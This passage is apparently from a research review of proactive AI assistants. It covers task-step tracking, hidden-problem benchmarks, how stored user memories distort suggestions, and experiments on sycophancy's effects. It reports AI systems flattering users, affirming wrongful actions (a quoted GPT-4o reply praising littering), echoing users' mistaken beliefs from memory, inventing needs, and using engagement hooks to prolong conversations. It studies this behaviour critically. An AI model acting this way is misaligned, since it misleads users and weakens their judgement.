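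Paying attention to something doesn't always mean a person needs help with it, though. ProAgent offered price comparisons for cheap everyday goods to someone who wanted them only for expensive items such as phones. It also gave bus times at stops that the wearer rarely used. These errors arose from personal preferences that can't be observed through a camera, and feedback from the wearers corrected some of the errors.

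A suggestion can also address the right topic at the wrong stage of a task. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone making tea. ProAgent recognised the kitchen but not that the person had nearly finished checking the water temperature, so it failed to give suitable help. The paper's own system, also called Pro²Assist, is another assistant for glasses and follows a task step by step. The user names the task, and the system finds instructions on WikiHow and converts them into an ordered list of steps. It tracks hand movements and keeps a record of completed steps. Because a single image can mislead, it marks a step as finished only after the next step dominates several recent predictions.

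On annotated videos, Pro²Assist identified the current step correctly 93.6% of the time. It was right 77.2% of the time about how far the person had got within the step, for example whether they had just started or were about to finish. This finer judgement matters most for a message such as "move on". When the system announced that a step was done, one participant making a sandwich complained, "I was still scooping peanut butter and wanted more". On the same videos, the system correctly judged whether to speak 86.9% of the time.

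Gumbo sometimes suggested a task that the participant had already completed or was just finishing. This mistake is likely when needs are inferred from screenshots, because the activity that shows a user's interest in a task is often the user doing it. More evidence of this kind would make Gumbo more confident but its suggestion less useful. To avoid the mistake, Gumbo would need to look for signs that the task was finished, such as a sent email or a booking confirmation.

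Out-of-date facts in an assistant's memory cause further irrelevant suggestions, even when its reading of the present situation is sound.

### Concrete help and generic offers

Some of the systems that Yang and colleagues compared with ProAgent tended to make offers like "Do you need help with your shopping?", which is on topic in any shop but gives the shopper no useful information. In a study, 20 participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and discounts, and often felt that being asked whether they needed help was an unnecessary interruption.

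Asking for consent makes sense before an assistant moves a meeting, but showing a bus time is harmless, and asking first only adds a step. However, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of wording, because the other systems also interrupted more often and in less relevant situations, for instance by reacting to subway advertisements while participants were looking at their phones. Participants may have disliked the questions partly because they came at bad moments.

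The participants were the same 20 people who had recorded 92 hours of their daily lives for the project. They had described their preferences in writing and marked the moments when they would have wanted help. They then rated the help that ProAgent and three other systems generated from situations the prototype had captured. Their familiarity with the project may have made them more sympathetic than strangers would be. They were also young, with an average age of 24.

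Participants were asked again after they had marked their recordings because people don't always recognise a need until they see the suggestion. Some hadn't marked a need for a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time, but found the reminder acceptable once they saw it. It would have counted as a false alarm if it had been compared with their original marks.

Xu and colleagues also studied 20 people, with an average age of 27, who wore the glasses while making tea, sandwiches or other simple food. These participants too supplied the recordings used to test the system.

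| | ProAgent | Pro²Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Help generated from captured daily life | Live guidance during an assigned task |
| Useful | 75% | 90% |
| Timing | More than 85% found it appropriate | 40% excellent, 55% acceptable |
| Intrusiveness | 75% not intrusive, 25% neutral | 55% minimally intrusive, 20% somewhat lengthy or excessive |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the two questionnaires offered different answer options. Pro²Assist also had the easier task. A person who names a recipe and asks for guidance has already revealed the goal, so Pro²Assist only had to infer the stage, while ProAgent had to work out whether its wearer wanted anything.

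Pro²Assist's study shows that an assistant can correctly identify the step a person is on and still tell them things they don't need to hear, because relevance depends on what they already know. Three-quarters of participants said the messages closely matched their progress, and those new to the task were especially likely to find them useful. Most of the people who found the messages lengthy or excessive had done the task before. They agreed with the content and timing but wanted a short reminder instead of full instructions.

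Xu and colleagues added a fairer comparison in which participants watched the same video with messages from four systems, in random order and without the systems' names. Participants rated Pro²Assist higher on relevance, timing and usefulness, and lower on intrusiveness. Loyalty to the project is therefore less likely to explain the preference, although participants were judging messages on a video rather than receiving them while doing the task themselves.

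### Needs without evidence

A language model may infer a need that nothing in the user's activity supports. Shaikh and colleagues occasionally saw their system invent applications that were not on the user's computer or connect two unrelated propositions. Users can easily spot such errors when they know the facts, but have more difficulty when an assistant reports a problem buried in dozens of documents, which is also when a proactive assistant could be most valuable.

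*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with a benchmark called PROBE. It consists of 1,000 invented workplaces, each with about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents. Each workplace has one hidden problem, often with the evidence spread over several documents. The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that would solve it. For example, if some documentation is missing, the right action might be to remind the person responsible, while rewriting the document or complaining to management would be plausible but worse.

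GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best at choosing and specifying the action, each scoring 0.40 out of 1. The best score for identifying the problem was 0.43. Models could earn half marks for getting the essentials right, so these scores are not the share of problems solved. Pasternak and colleagues analysed the mistakes of five models and found that 65% to 85% of the failures to identify a problem involved the wrong underlying cause. Many also named the wrong person. An assistant that made these mistakes might chase a colleague for a report that someone else had delayed.

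GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.42 for identifying the problem, almost as high as the best models, but was very poor at finding the relevant documents. Pasternak and colleagues describe such answers as "right for the wrong reasons". The guesses were little help in practice, since the model scored only 0.20 for the action. DeepSeek-R1 found more of the evidence than GPT-4.1-mini but scored 0.04 for identifying the problem, because it described problems in generic terms.

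Pasternak and colleagues also tested agents that had to search for documents instead of receiving them all at once. These agents scored 0.02 or less for identifying the problem. Without a request to start from, they had no obvious words to search for. Looking up evidence can still help once an assistant has a lead. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people approved of more reminders when the model had consulted the user's files or databases.

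PROBE's difficulty comes partly from the amount of text. When three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science received short summaries of only the relevant documents, they averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem, and one scored 0.46. Nobody tested people on the full workplaces, so it is unclear how a careful human assistant would have done.

*TIDE* (2026) reports a harder test that uses PROBE's data and method but puts four to six problems in each workplace. Models that read everything once tended to report the most obvious problems and make generic or speculative claims about others. The TIDE method asks for a few problems at a time, in up to ten rounds, and shows the model what it has already found. It also gives the model 20 templates that describe common kinds of problem and the evidence for them. One template covers conflicting versions of a document that delay an approval.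 The model should find both versions, confirm that they differ, and connect them to a deadline and a person who can resolve the conflict.

The table shows how well each model identified the hidden problems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Single reading | TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 32 | 51 |

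Repeated attempts account for some of the improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 only criticised and rewrote its own list several times, its score reached 33. The same procedure lowered GPT-5 mini's score to 41, so repeated revision does not reliably help.

Neither test shows how often these models would bother a user for no reason. Every workplace in PROBE contains a problem, so a model never has to conclude that everything is fine. *TIDE*'s scoring ignores predictions that match no real problem, so a model could find all five problems and invent twenty more without losing marks.

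## How stored memories of a user distort suggestions

A user's remark stored in an assistant's memory can influence its suggestions months later. This helps when the remark is relevant to what the user needs at that point, but does harm when the assistant brings it up where it doesn't belong or treats the user's opinion as fact.

### From a remark to a suggestion

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how memory typically works. A language model extracts short statements about the user from past conversations, and the software stores these statements, which developers call memories. When the user returns, the software retrieves some of them and adds them to the model's input, next to the new message. The model itself doesn't change, and it has to determine whether the memories are relevant.

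*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to insert a fixed list of memories at the start of each conversation instead of selecting them for each message. Other systems search for the memories closest in meaning to the new message. An assistant that draws on a person's whole digital life has to search. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the feature that connects Gemini to Gmail and Google Photos, notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed what the model can read at once by orders of magnitude.

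Suppose Helen tells her assistant in March that she is training for a marathon and never takes rest days because they reduce her fitness. The assistant replies that muscles need rest to recover. The software then stores one sentence: "Helen is training for a marathon and believes rest days reduce her fitness." That stored sentence can distort later suggestions in several ways.

In May, Helen's calendar shows her parents coming to lunch, and the assistant proposes a high-carbohydrate menu for runners. This is irrelevant, since she needs a lunch her parents will enjoy. Over the next week it recommends a running podcast, running gloves as a present for a colleague, and a running route near her hotel. She might have welcomed any one of these, but together they are repetitive. Then it advises her to skip Tuesday's long run because her emails last Wednesday contained more typing errors than usual.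 The advice may be sound, but Helen finds it unsettling that the assistant has compared her training with her work. Finally, her physiotherapist emails to say she should rest a sore shin for two weeks, and the assistant suggests a gentle daily run to keep her fit. This is sycophantic, because it puts Helen's belief above the physiotherapist's advice.

The stored sentence is accurate throughout, so checking memories for errors would not have prevented any of this. Deleting it could prevent useful suggestions, such as a reminder that registration for the race closes on Friday.

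Other bad suggestions start from a wrong or outdated memory. Venkatachary warns that Gemini might recommend heavy metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets the user bought for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume, wrongly, that the user loves golf. Corrections don't always help, so a user who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google gives no figures for how often these faults occur.

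### Memories that intrude

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call the excessive use of personal details over-personalisation. They built profiles of 20 people from long recorded dialogues and wrote 1,700 questions designed to make an assistant misuse those profiles. Six language models answered the questions, both without memory and with each of four memory systems. Another language model scored the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy, and the researchers measured repetition by how similar the answers to different questions were. The table shows the scores of GPT-4o mini without memory and with Mem0, a widely used memory system. A score of 100 is best.

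| Problem | Example | No memory | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, unrelated topic | A keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS | 99.9 | 48.2 |
| Irrelevance, similar topic | A basketball player asks how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging | 99.6 | 46.2 |
| Repetition | A user asks several different questions about working from home | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Sycophancy about facts | An engineer at an electric-car company assumes that electric cars never cause emissions | 81.0 | 44.4 |
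| Sycophancy about memories | A user asks the assistant to recall a stay abroad they never mentioned | 68.5 | 22.2 |
| Sycophancy about values | A campaigner wants agreement that opponents deserve exclusion from society | 83.4 | 51.0 |

The result for false memories is surprising because an assistant with a record of past conversations should be better able to notice that the record doesn't mention the stay abroad.

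Across all models and memory systems, the overall score was 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without. This doesn't show how often memory causes harm, because human reviewers kept a question in the benchmark only if they found the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the answer without it.

The scores are more useful for comparing memory systems. Systems that build elaborate profiles generally did worse than a plain search of past dialogue. With GPT-4o mini, the advantage of plain search came mostly from its score of 77.6 on unrelated topics, far above Mem0's, but it was more sycophantic than Mem0 about facts and values.

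Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave the retrieved memories, relative to their length, more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is the weight a model gives each part of its input as it computes a response. The high weight on memories fits the pattern in the scores, but it doesn't prove that the memories changed the answers.

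*PersistBench* tests a related fault called cross-domain leakage, in which memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. It tests this with 200 questions, each accompanied by an average of about ten memories. Leakage was worst when memories about education affected answers about health. Of 18 models, GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 4% of the questions. The worst model failed on 91%, and the median failure rate was 53%.

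Pulipaka and colleagues made their test hard by using an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and by counting a question as failed if even one of three answers was bad. A failure rate of 53% could therefore mean that as few as 18% of individual answers were bad. But the failures did depend on the particular memories. Shuffling the memories between questions cut failure rates to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level.

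*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge answers based on their own lives, which neither benchmark did. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their ChatGPT histories, along with facts about themselves and recent events. They then compared an answer that used these memories with one that didn't. The table shows how their preferences changed with the instructions the model received.

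| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The study used the 15 questions per person for which memory made the most difference, so everyday answers would probably divide people less. Preferences depended more on the model than on the instruction. With the middle instruction, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

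Automated judges favored personal details much more than the participants did. When participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while two automated judges that could see the memories chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well with such judges would probably make it mention the user's life too often.

### Beliefs that count as evidence

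A memory can be relevant to a question without being evidence for an answer. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the assistant they learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. When the researchers put misleading memories like this before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2% and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

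*PersistBench* found this problem in almost every model. Its 200 sycophancy questions are neutrally worded, but the stored memories reveal what the user believes or how they see themselves. The median failure rate was 97%, and only GPT-5.2, at 59%, failed on fewer than 80% of the questions. The strict scoring also inflates these figures. Under this rule, a 97% failure rate means that at least about a third of individual answers were sycophantic, though the true share could be much higher.

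Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, investigated where the distortion arises. They used science and medical questions with known answers, and moral questions on which most people agree. For each question, they had language models write a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible mistake. One of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) then processed the conversation, and a model answered the original question with the resulting memories in its input. For comparison, the model also answered with the whole conversation in its input, and with no earlier material. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly with no earlier material but answered with the user's mistake when given the memories or the conversation.

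A few sentences extracted from a conversation can mislead a model far more than the whole conversation. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 5.7% with the whole conversation, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medicine, the rate never exceeded 3.7%.

This seems to happen because extraction tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's objection, as in Helen's case. Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant in the conversation had supported the mistake, and still 42.1% when the assistant had argued against it. Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% for the same comparison.

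The way the software presents the text also affects sycophancy. Across the three systems, the sycophancy rate on moral questions averaged 31.2%. It fell to 21.4% when the model received the whole conversation labelled as memories, and to 20.0% when it received the extracted memories presented as a conversation. The label alone may lead a model to give a statement more weight.

Memory can also carry corrections. If the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate dropped from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also tested users who had been right about questions that the model got wrong. The model then switched to the right answer on about 87% of the moral questions with Mem0 or MemOS, and on 38% to 43% of the scientific and medical questions with the three systems. The moral figure comes from few cases, since GPT-5.2 initially got only about 5% of the 200 moral questions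 wrong. An assistant that ignored everything its user believed would avoid the user's mistakes but also lose these corrections.

### Profiles and past conversations

Memories extracted from invented conversations may be unusually misleading. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students took their everyday questions to a chatbot, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

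| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction influenced the models more than the facts about the student did. Some of the increase did not require personal information, since unrelated conversations with no details about the student made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points more.

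Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separately tested the effects of a user profile and past conversations. They wrote 3,298 messages to tempt an assistant into agreeing with invented users, and counted only agreement with claims it should have challenged. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Someone else's profile made little difference. Without a profile, long personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they were another person's, while long conversations about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

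A description that fits the user therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of a long or personal input. Its position also matters, since the total increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. An assistant that inserts a short profile just before writing a suggestion may be using the riskiest arrangement.

All 14 models became more sycophantic when the matching profile was placed directly before the message, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. It is hard to tell from one test which models are safe. GPT 5.1 withstood the students' profiles, but Mem0's memories swayed its successor, GPT-5.2, on two-fifths of the moral questions. The studies also count different things, and Jain and colleagues' increases may be much larger because they counted every answer without criticism.

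### Answers and unrequested suggestions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers to questions, so applying it to proactive assistants requires an inference. Pulipaka and colleagues explicitly left out agents that plan and use tools, and Hu and colleagues tested only single questions.

Irrelevance and repetition are probably worse in unrequested suggestions than in answers to questions. A question about HTTPS sets the topic, so a keen cook who gets an answer full of kitchen metaphors still learns something about HTTPS. Without a question, the assistant may take the topic as well as the details from memory. If running is the most prominent fact it has stored about Helen, it will keep suggesting things related to running.

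The inference is weaker for sycophancy because many of the test questions ask directly about the mistaken belief or invite agreement, while a proactive assistant might never raise the subject. But it can also act on a belief without discussing it, as when the assistant planned Helen's daily runs. Helen would then see a training plan, but no statement about rest days that she could question.

A proactive assistant can also stay silent when a memory is doubtful, whereas the models in these tests had to answer. It is unknown whether assistants stay silent when they should. The benchmarks also don't measure how unsettling a suggestion feels, which may matter more when the user didn't ask for it. According to Venkatachary, Google aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks.

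### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two ways of selecting them: keeping only memories above a threshold of similarity to the question, and having a second language model choose. Bensal and colleagues instead changed either what Mem0 stored or how the model was told to treat the stored memories, without changing how memories were selected. The first two rows of the table come from Pulipaka and colleagues, and the other three come from Bensal and colleagues, who measured sycophancy on moral questions.

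| Remedy | Misuse of memory | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Require 60% similarity | Leakage 50% → 0%, sycophancy 88% → 14% | Failure to use helpful memories 20% → 97% |
| Have a second model choose | Leakage 50% → 31%, sycophancy almost unchanged | Failure to use helpful memories 19% → 27% |
| Warn that memories may be misconceptions | Sycophancy 41% → 27% | Correct recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Extract the assistant's replies too | Sycophancy 41% → 20% | Correct recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
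| Store a summary of the conversation | Sycophancy 41% → 13% | Correct recall 73.6% → 75.7% |

The similarity threshold prevented harm mainly by making memory useless. The second model was more selective but did little to reduce sycophancy, probably because a user's belief about a subject seems highly relevant when that subject comes up.

Summaries were about as short as the extracted memories, but they did best because they preserved the assistant's objections. They are not yet a complete replacement because Bensal and colleagues' version can't reconcile new information with old summaries, so contradictions would accumulate over months of use. Their method of extracting the assistant's replies relabels those replies as the user's. Helen's memory might then record that she believes both that rest days reduce fitness and that muscles need rest.

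Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. The strongest method improved scores on *OP-Bench* by up to 20.0% but lowered scores on a test of remembering past conversations by up to 8.5%. Two gentler methods kept recall stable but improved *OP-Bench* scores by at most 6.7%.

Organising memories better may reduce leakage with less loss of usefulness. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models on *PersistBench*, their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average without making the memories less useful. Pulipaka and colleagues also got a better balance between leakage and usefulness with an automatically optimised instruction to distinguish directly relevant memories from the rest and never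 treat the user's opinions as facts.

Developers could also train assistants on what users prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a model that correctly predicted which answer a participant would strongly prefer in 72.8% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the best automated judge. Nobody has yet used it to train an assistant, and doing so might teach the assistant to write longer answers with more headings instead of using memory well. More headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors that a participant would prefer the answer with memory.

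## Sycophancy in suggestions about what a user needs

Most tests of sycophancy start from something the user says, such as a mistaken claim or a request for an opinion on a poem. An assistant that speaks first has no such prompt, but messages, files and stored memories may indicate what the user would like to hear.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the user has given a cue that invites agreement, though the response needn't contain anything false. The cue may be an implied belief or preference, so an excited message to a friend could count as one.

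*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts chatbots with skilled human flatterers, who may steer the conversation towards subjects that invite praise, or endorse an opinion before the other person has finished stating it. Chatbots mostly wait for the user to reveal a view before flattering them, which the paper attributes to training that rewards responding to the user's input. A proactive assistant chooses its own subjects, so it has some of the same opportunities to flatter as a person.

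### Four forms of sycophantic suggestion

The definition of sycophancy covers at least four kinds of unrequested suggestion. These kinds come from applying the definition to proactive assistants, and nobody has tested them as a classification.

Suppose Helen is thinking of leaving her job to open a café. Her assistant can read the business plan she is drafting, her bank balance and her excited messages to her brother.

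The assistant might suggest only what Helen already favours. If she wants to open a café, it might send her listings for vacant premises and interviews with successful café owners every morning, but never suggest talking to someone whose café closed. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, calls a similar fault in answers "preference mirroring". Following a preference is often harmless, as when the assistant suggests a fish restaurant because Helen likes fish. The café suggestions are sycophantic because Helen needs to know whether the business would survive, and they make that harder to find out.

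The assistant might also praise work that needs correction. When Helen saves a new draft, it congratulates her on a thorough plan, although the budget leaves out her own salary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put praising someone's plans or work without enough criticism in a separate category from flattering beliefs about the person. If the assistant also pointed out the missing salary, the praise might only soften the correction.

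Third, the assistant may leave out a need the user would not want to hear about. For example, it works out that Helen's savings would last four months at the planned rent, but doesn't tell her. Helen can't distinguish this from an ordinary missed need, where the assistant never did the calculation or judged that the news could wait. The omission is sycophantic if the assistant would have told her something equally important that she wanted to hear.

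Lastly, the assistant might suggest further steps mainly to prolong the conversation. Helen has settled on a name for the café. The assistant offers to design a logo, then a matching menu, and then says it has a brilliant idea that it will share tomorrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, lists tactics like these, including withholding information that the assistant could give at once, as "engagement hooks", which it defines as extending the conversation beyond what the user asked for. That definition can't be applied directly to proactive assistants, because all their suggestions go beyond what the user asked for. A better test is whether the next step is worth Helen's time.

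Prolonging a conversation fits the definition of sycophancy least well, since an assistant can do it without pleasing anyone. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbots that try to stop people from leaving, notes that angry users may write more to complain. But flattery may also keep people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations tended to continue longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have drawn more such messages.

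Researchers don't agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject. Of these, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, while 16 covered subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as selecting evidence or omitting alternatives. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work.

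Ye and colleagues also had 106 experts rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and subtly favouring the user's opinions averaged 1.20, about the same as doing so openly. But subtle behaviour directed at the user as a person, which included omitting feedback that might hurt their feelings, averaged only 0.14. Most of these experts would probably call the one-sided café suggestions sycophantic, but they might disagree about an assistant that kept quiet about Helen's savings to spare her feelings.

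### What affirmation does to people

The best-known evidence on the effects of sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral affirmed what users had done or proposed to do, counting only replies that clearly took a side. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

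The inputs came from three collections:

- **Everyday requests for advice (3,027).** People endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models' average was 48% higher. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so this seems to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87%, rather than a rise from 39% to 58%.
- **Posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts (2,000).** The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0%, because Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
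- **Statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a signature (6,560).** The models endorsed 47%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, recounts one of the Reddit cases. Someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top-rated human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o blamed the park and told the user, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

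Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these also varied whether the reply's style was warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

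The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings, compared with the critical ones.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation, or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

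Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In both the experiment that varied style and the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it.

A warm tone didn't change the effect on people's judgement. Participants trusted a supposed human adviser more than one they knew was an AI, but the AI's endorsement influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. This could matter for proactive assistants, because suggestions based on bank balances and calendars may seem more objective than a chatbot's opinion.

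The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no group that went without advice, so they don't show that people would have been better off without the AI. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. If the same is true of unrequested help, an assistant that sends Helen a list of premises without comment may seem to endorse the café.

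In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng accepted the causal finding and described sycophancy as a predictable result of training models on users' preferences, but questioned the comparison with people. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's argument that highly rated online comments may not represent real social life, where people are sycophantic too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

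Cheng and colleagues agreed in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often regard AI as neutral. They had reached the same conclusion using judgements from paid online workers, but left open whether a user's friends would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

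This disagreement affects the 49% figure much more than the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and needed no human baseline. Choosing a human baseline for a proactive assistant would be even harder, because a stranger on Reddit has no duty to warn Helen about her savings, but an accountant with access to the same records might have one.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of help

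If a developer had asked Cheng and colleagues' participants which chatbot was better, they would have chosen the one that made them less willing to apologise. A user's satisfaction reflects how a suggestion felt when it arrived, so it can be low even when the suggestion contains a useful but unwelcome fact.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares users' ratings with other measures of performance for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. But after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions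 and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respectfulness and averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one version. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

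These results show that a large difference in satisfaction between assistants doesn't necessarily indicate which one is more accurate or produces better work. They don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. Participants may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement.

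More flattery doesn't always please people more. The two sycophantic versions got no higher ratings than the one without special instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a slight preference for an ordinary chatbot over one instructed to be more sycophantic. Its 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Before each choice, they said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with one of the two chatbots or decided without a chat.

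The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as without a chat. Participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

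This is the strongest evidence against the view that sycophantic advice is worse than none. It seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but in both studies more sycophantic advice distorted people's judgement more. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that got no advice, and their ordinary chatbot still gave many arguments against the participant's leaning. They think people learned from those arguments and discounted the flattery.

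Their result may not carry over to unrequested suggestions. The balance of arguments predicted participants' choices better than flattery did, so a suggestion's one-sidedness may matter more than its tone. A notification may contain only one argument, whereas a conversation has room for both sides. If the assistant sends Helen an enthusiastic message about her café that leaves out a fact about her savings, she can discount the enthusiasm but can't work out the missing fact from the message.

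Sycophancy might also be profitable when agreement itself earns no reward. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating how far its answers differ from those beliefs. Helen would probably check a cheerful forecast for her café less carefully than a warning that it will fail, so errors in the forecast are less likely to damage the assistant's reputation.

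Some users notice sycophancy and try to prevent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8% of the user discussions it analysed concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. One user recommended asking neutral questions that don't hint at the preferred answer. This doesn't work when a proactive assistant makes an unprompted suggestion, because the user hasn't asked a question and the assistant may already have read messages in which they say what they hope for.

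### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

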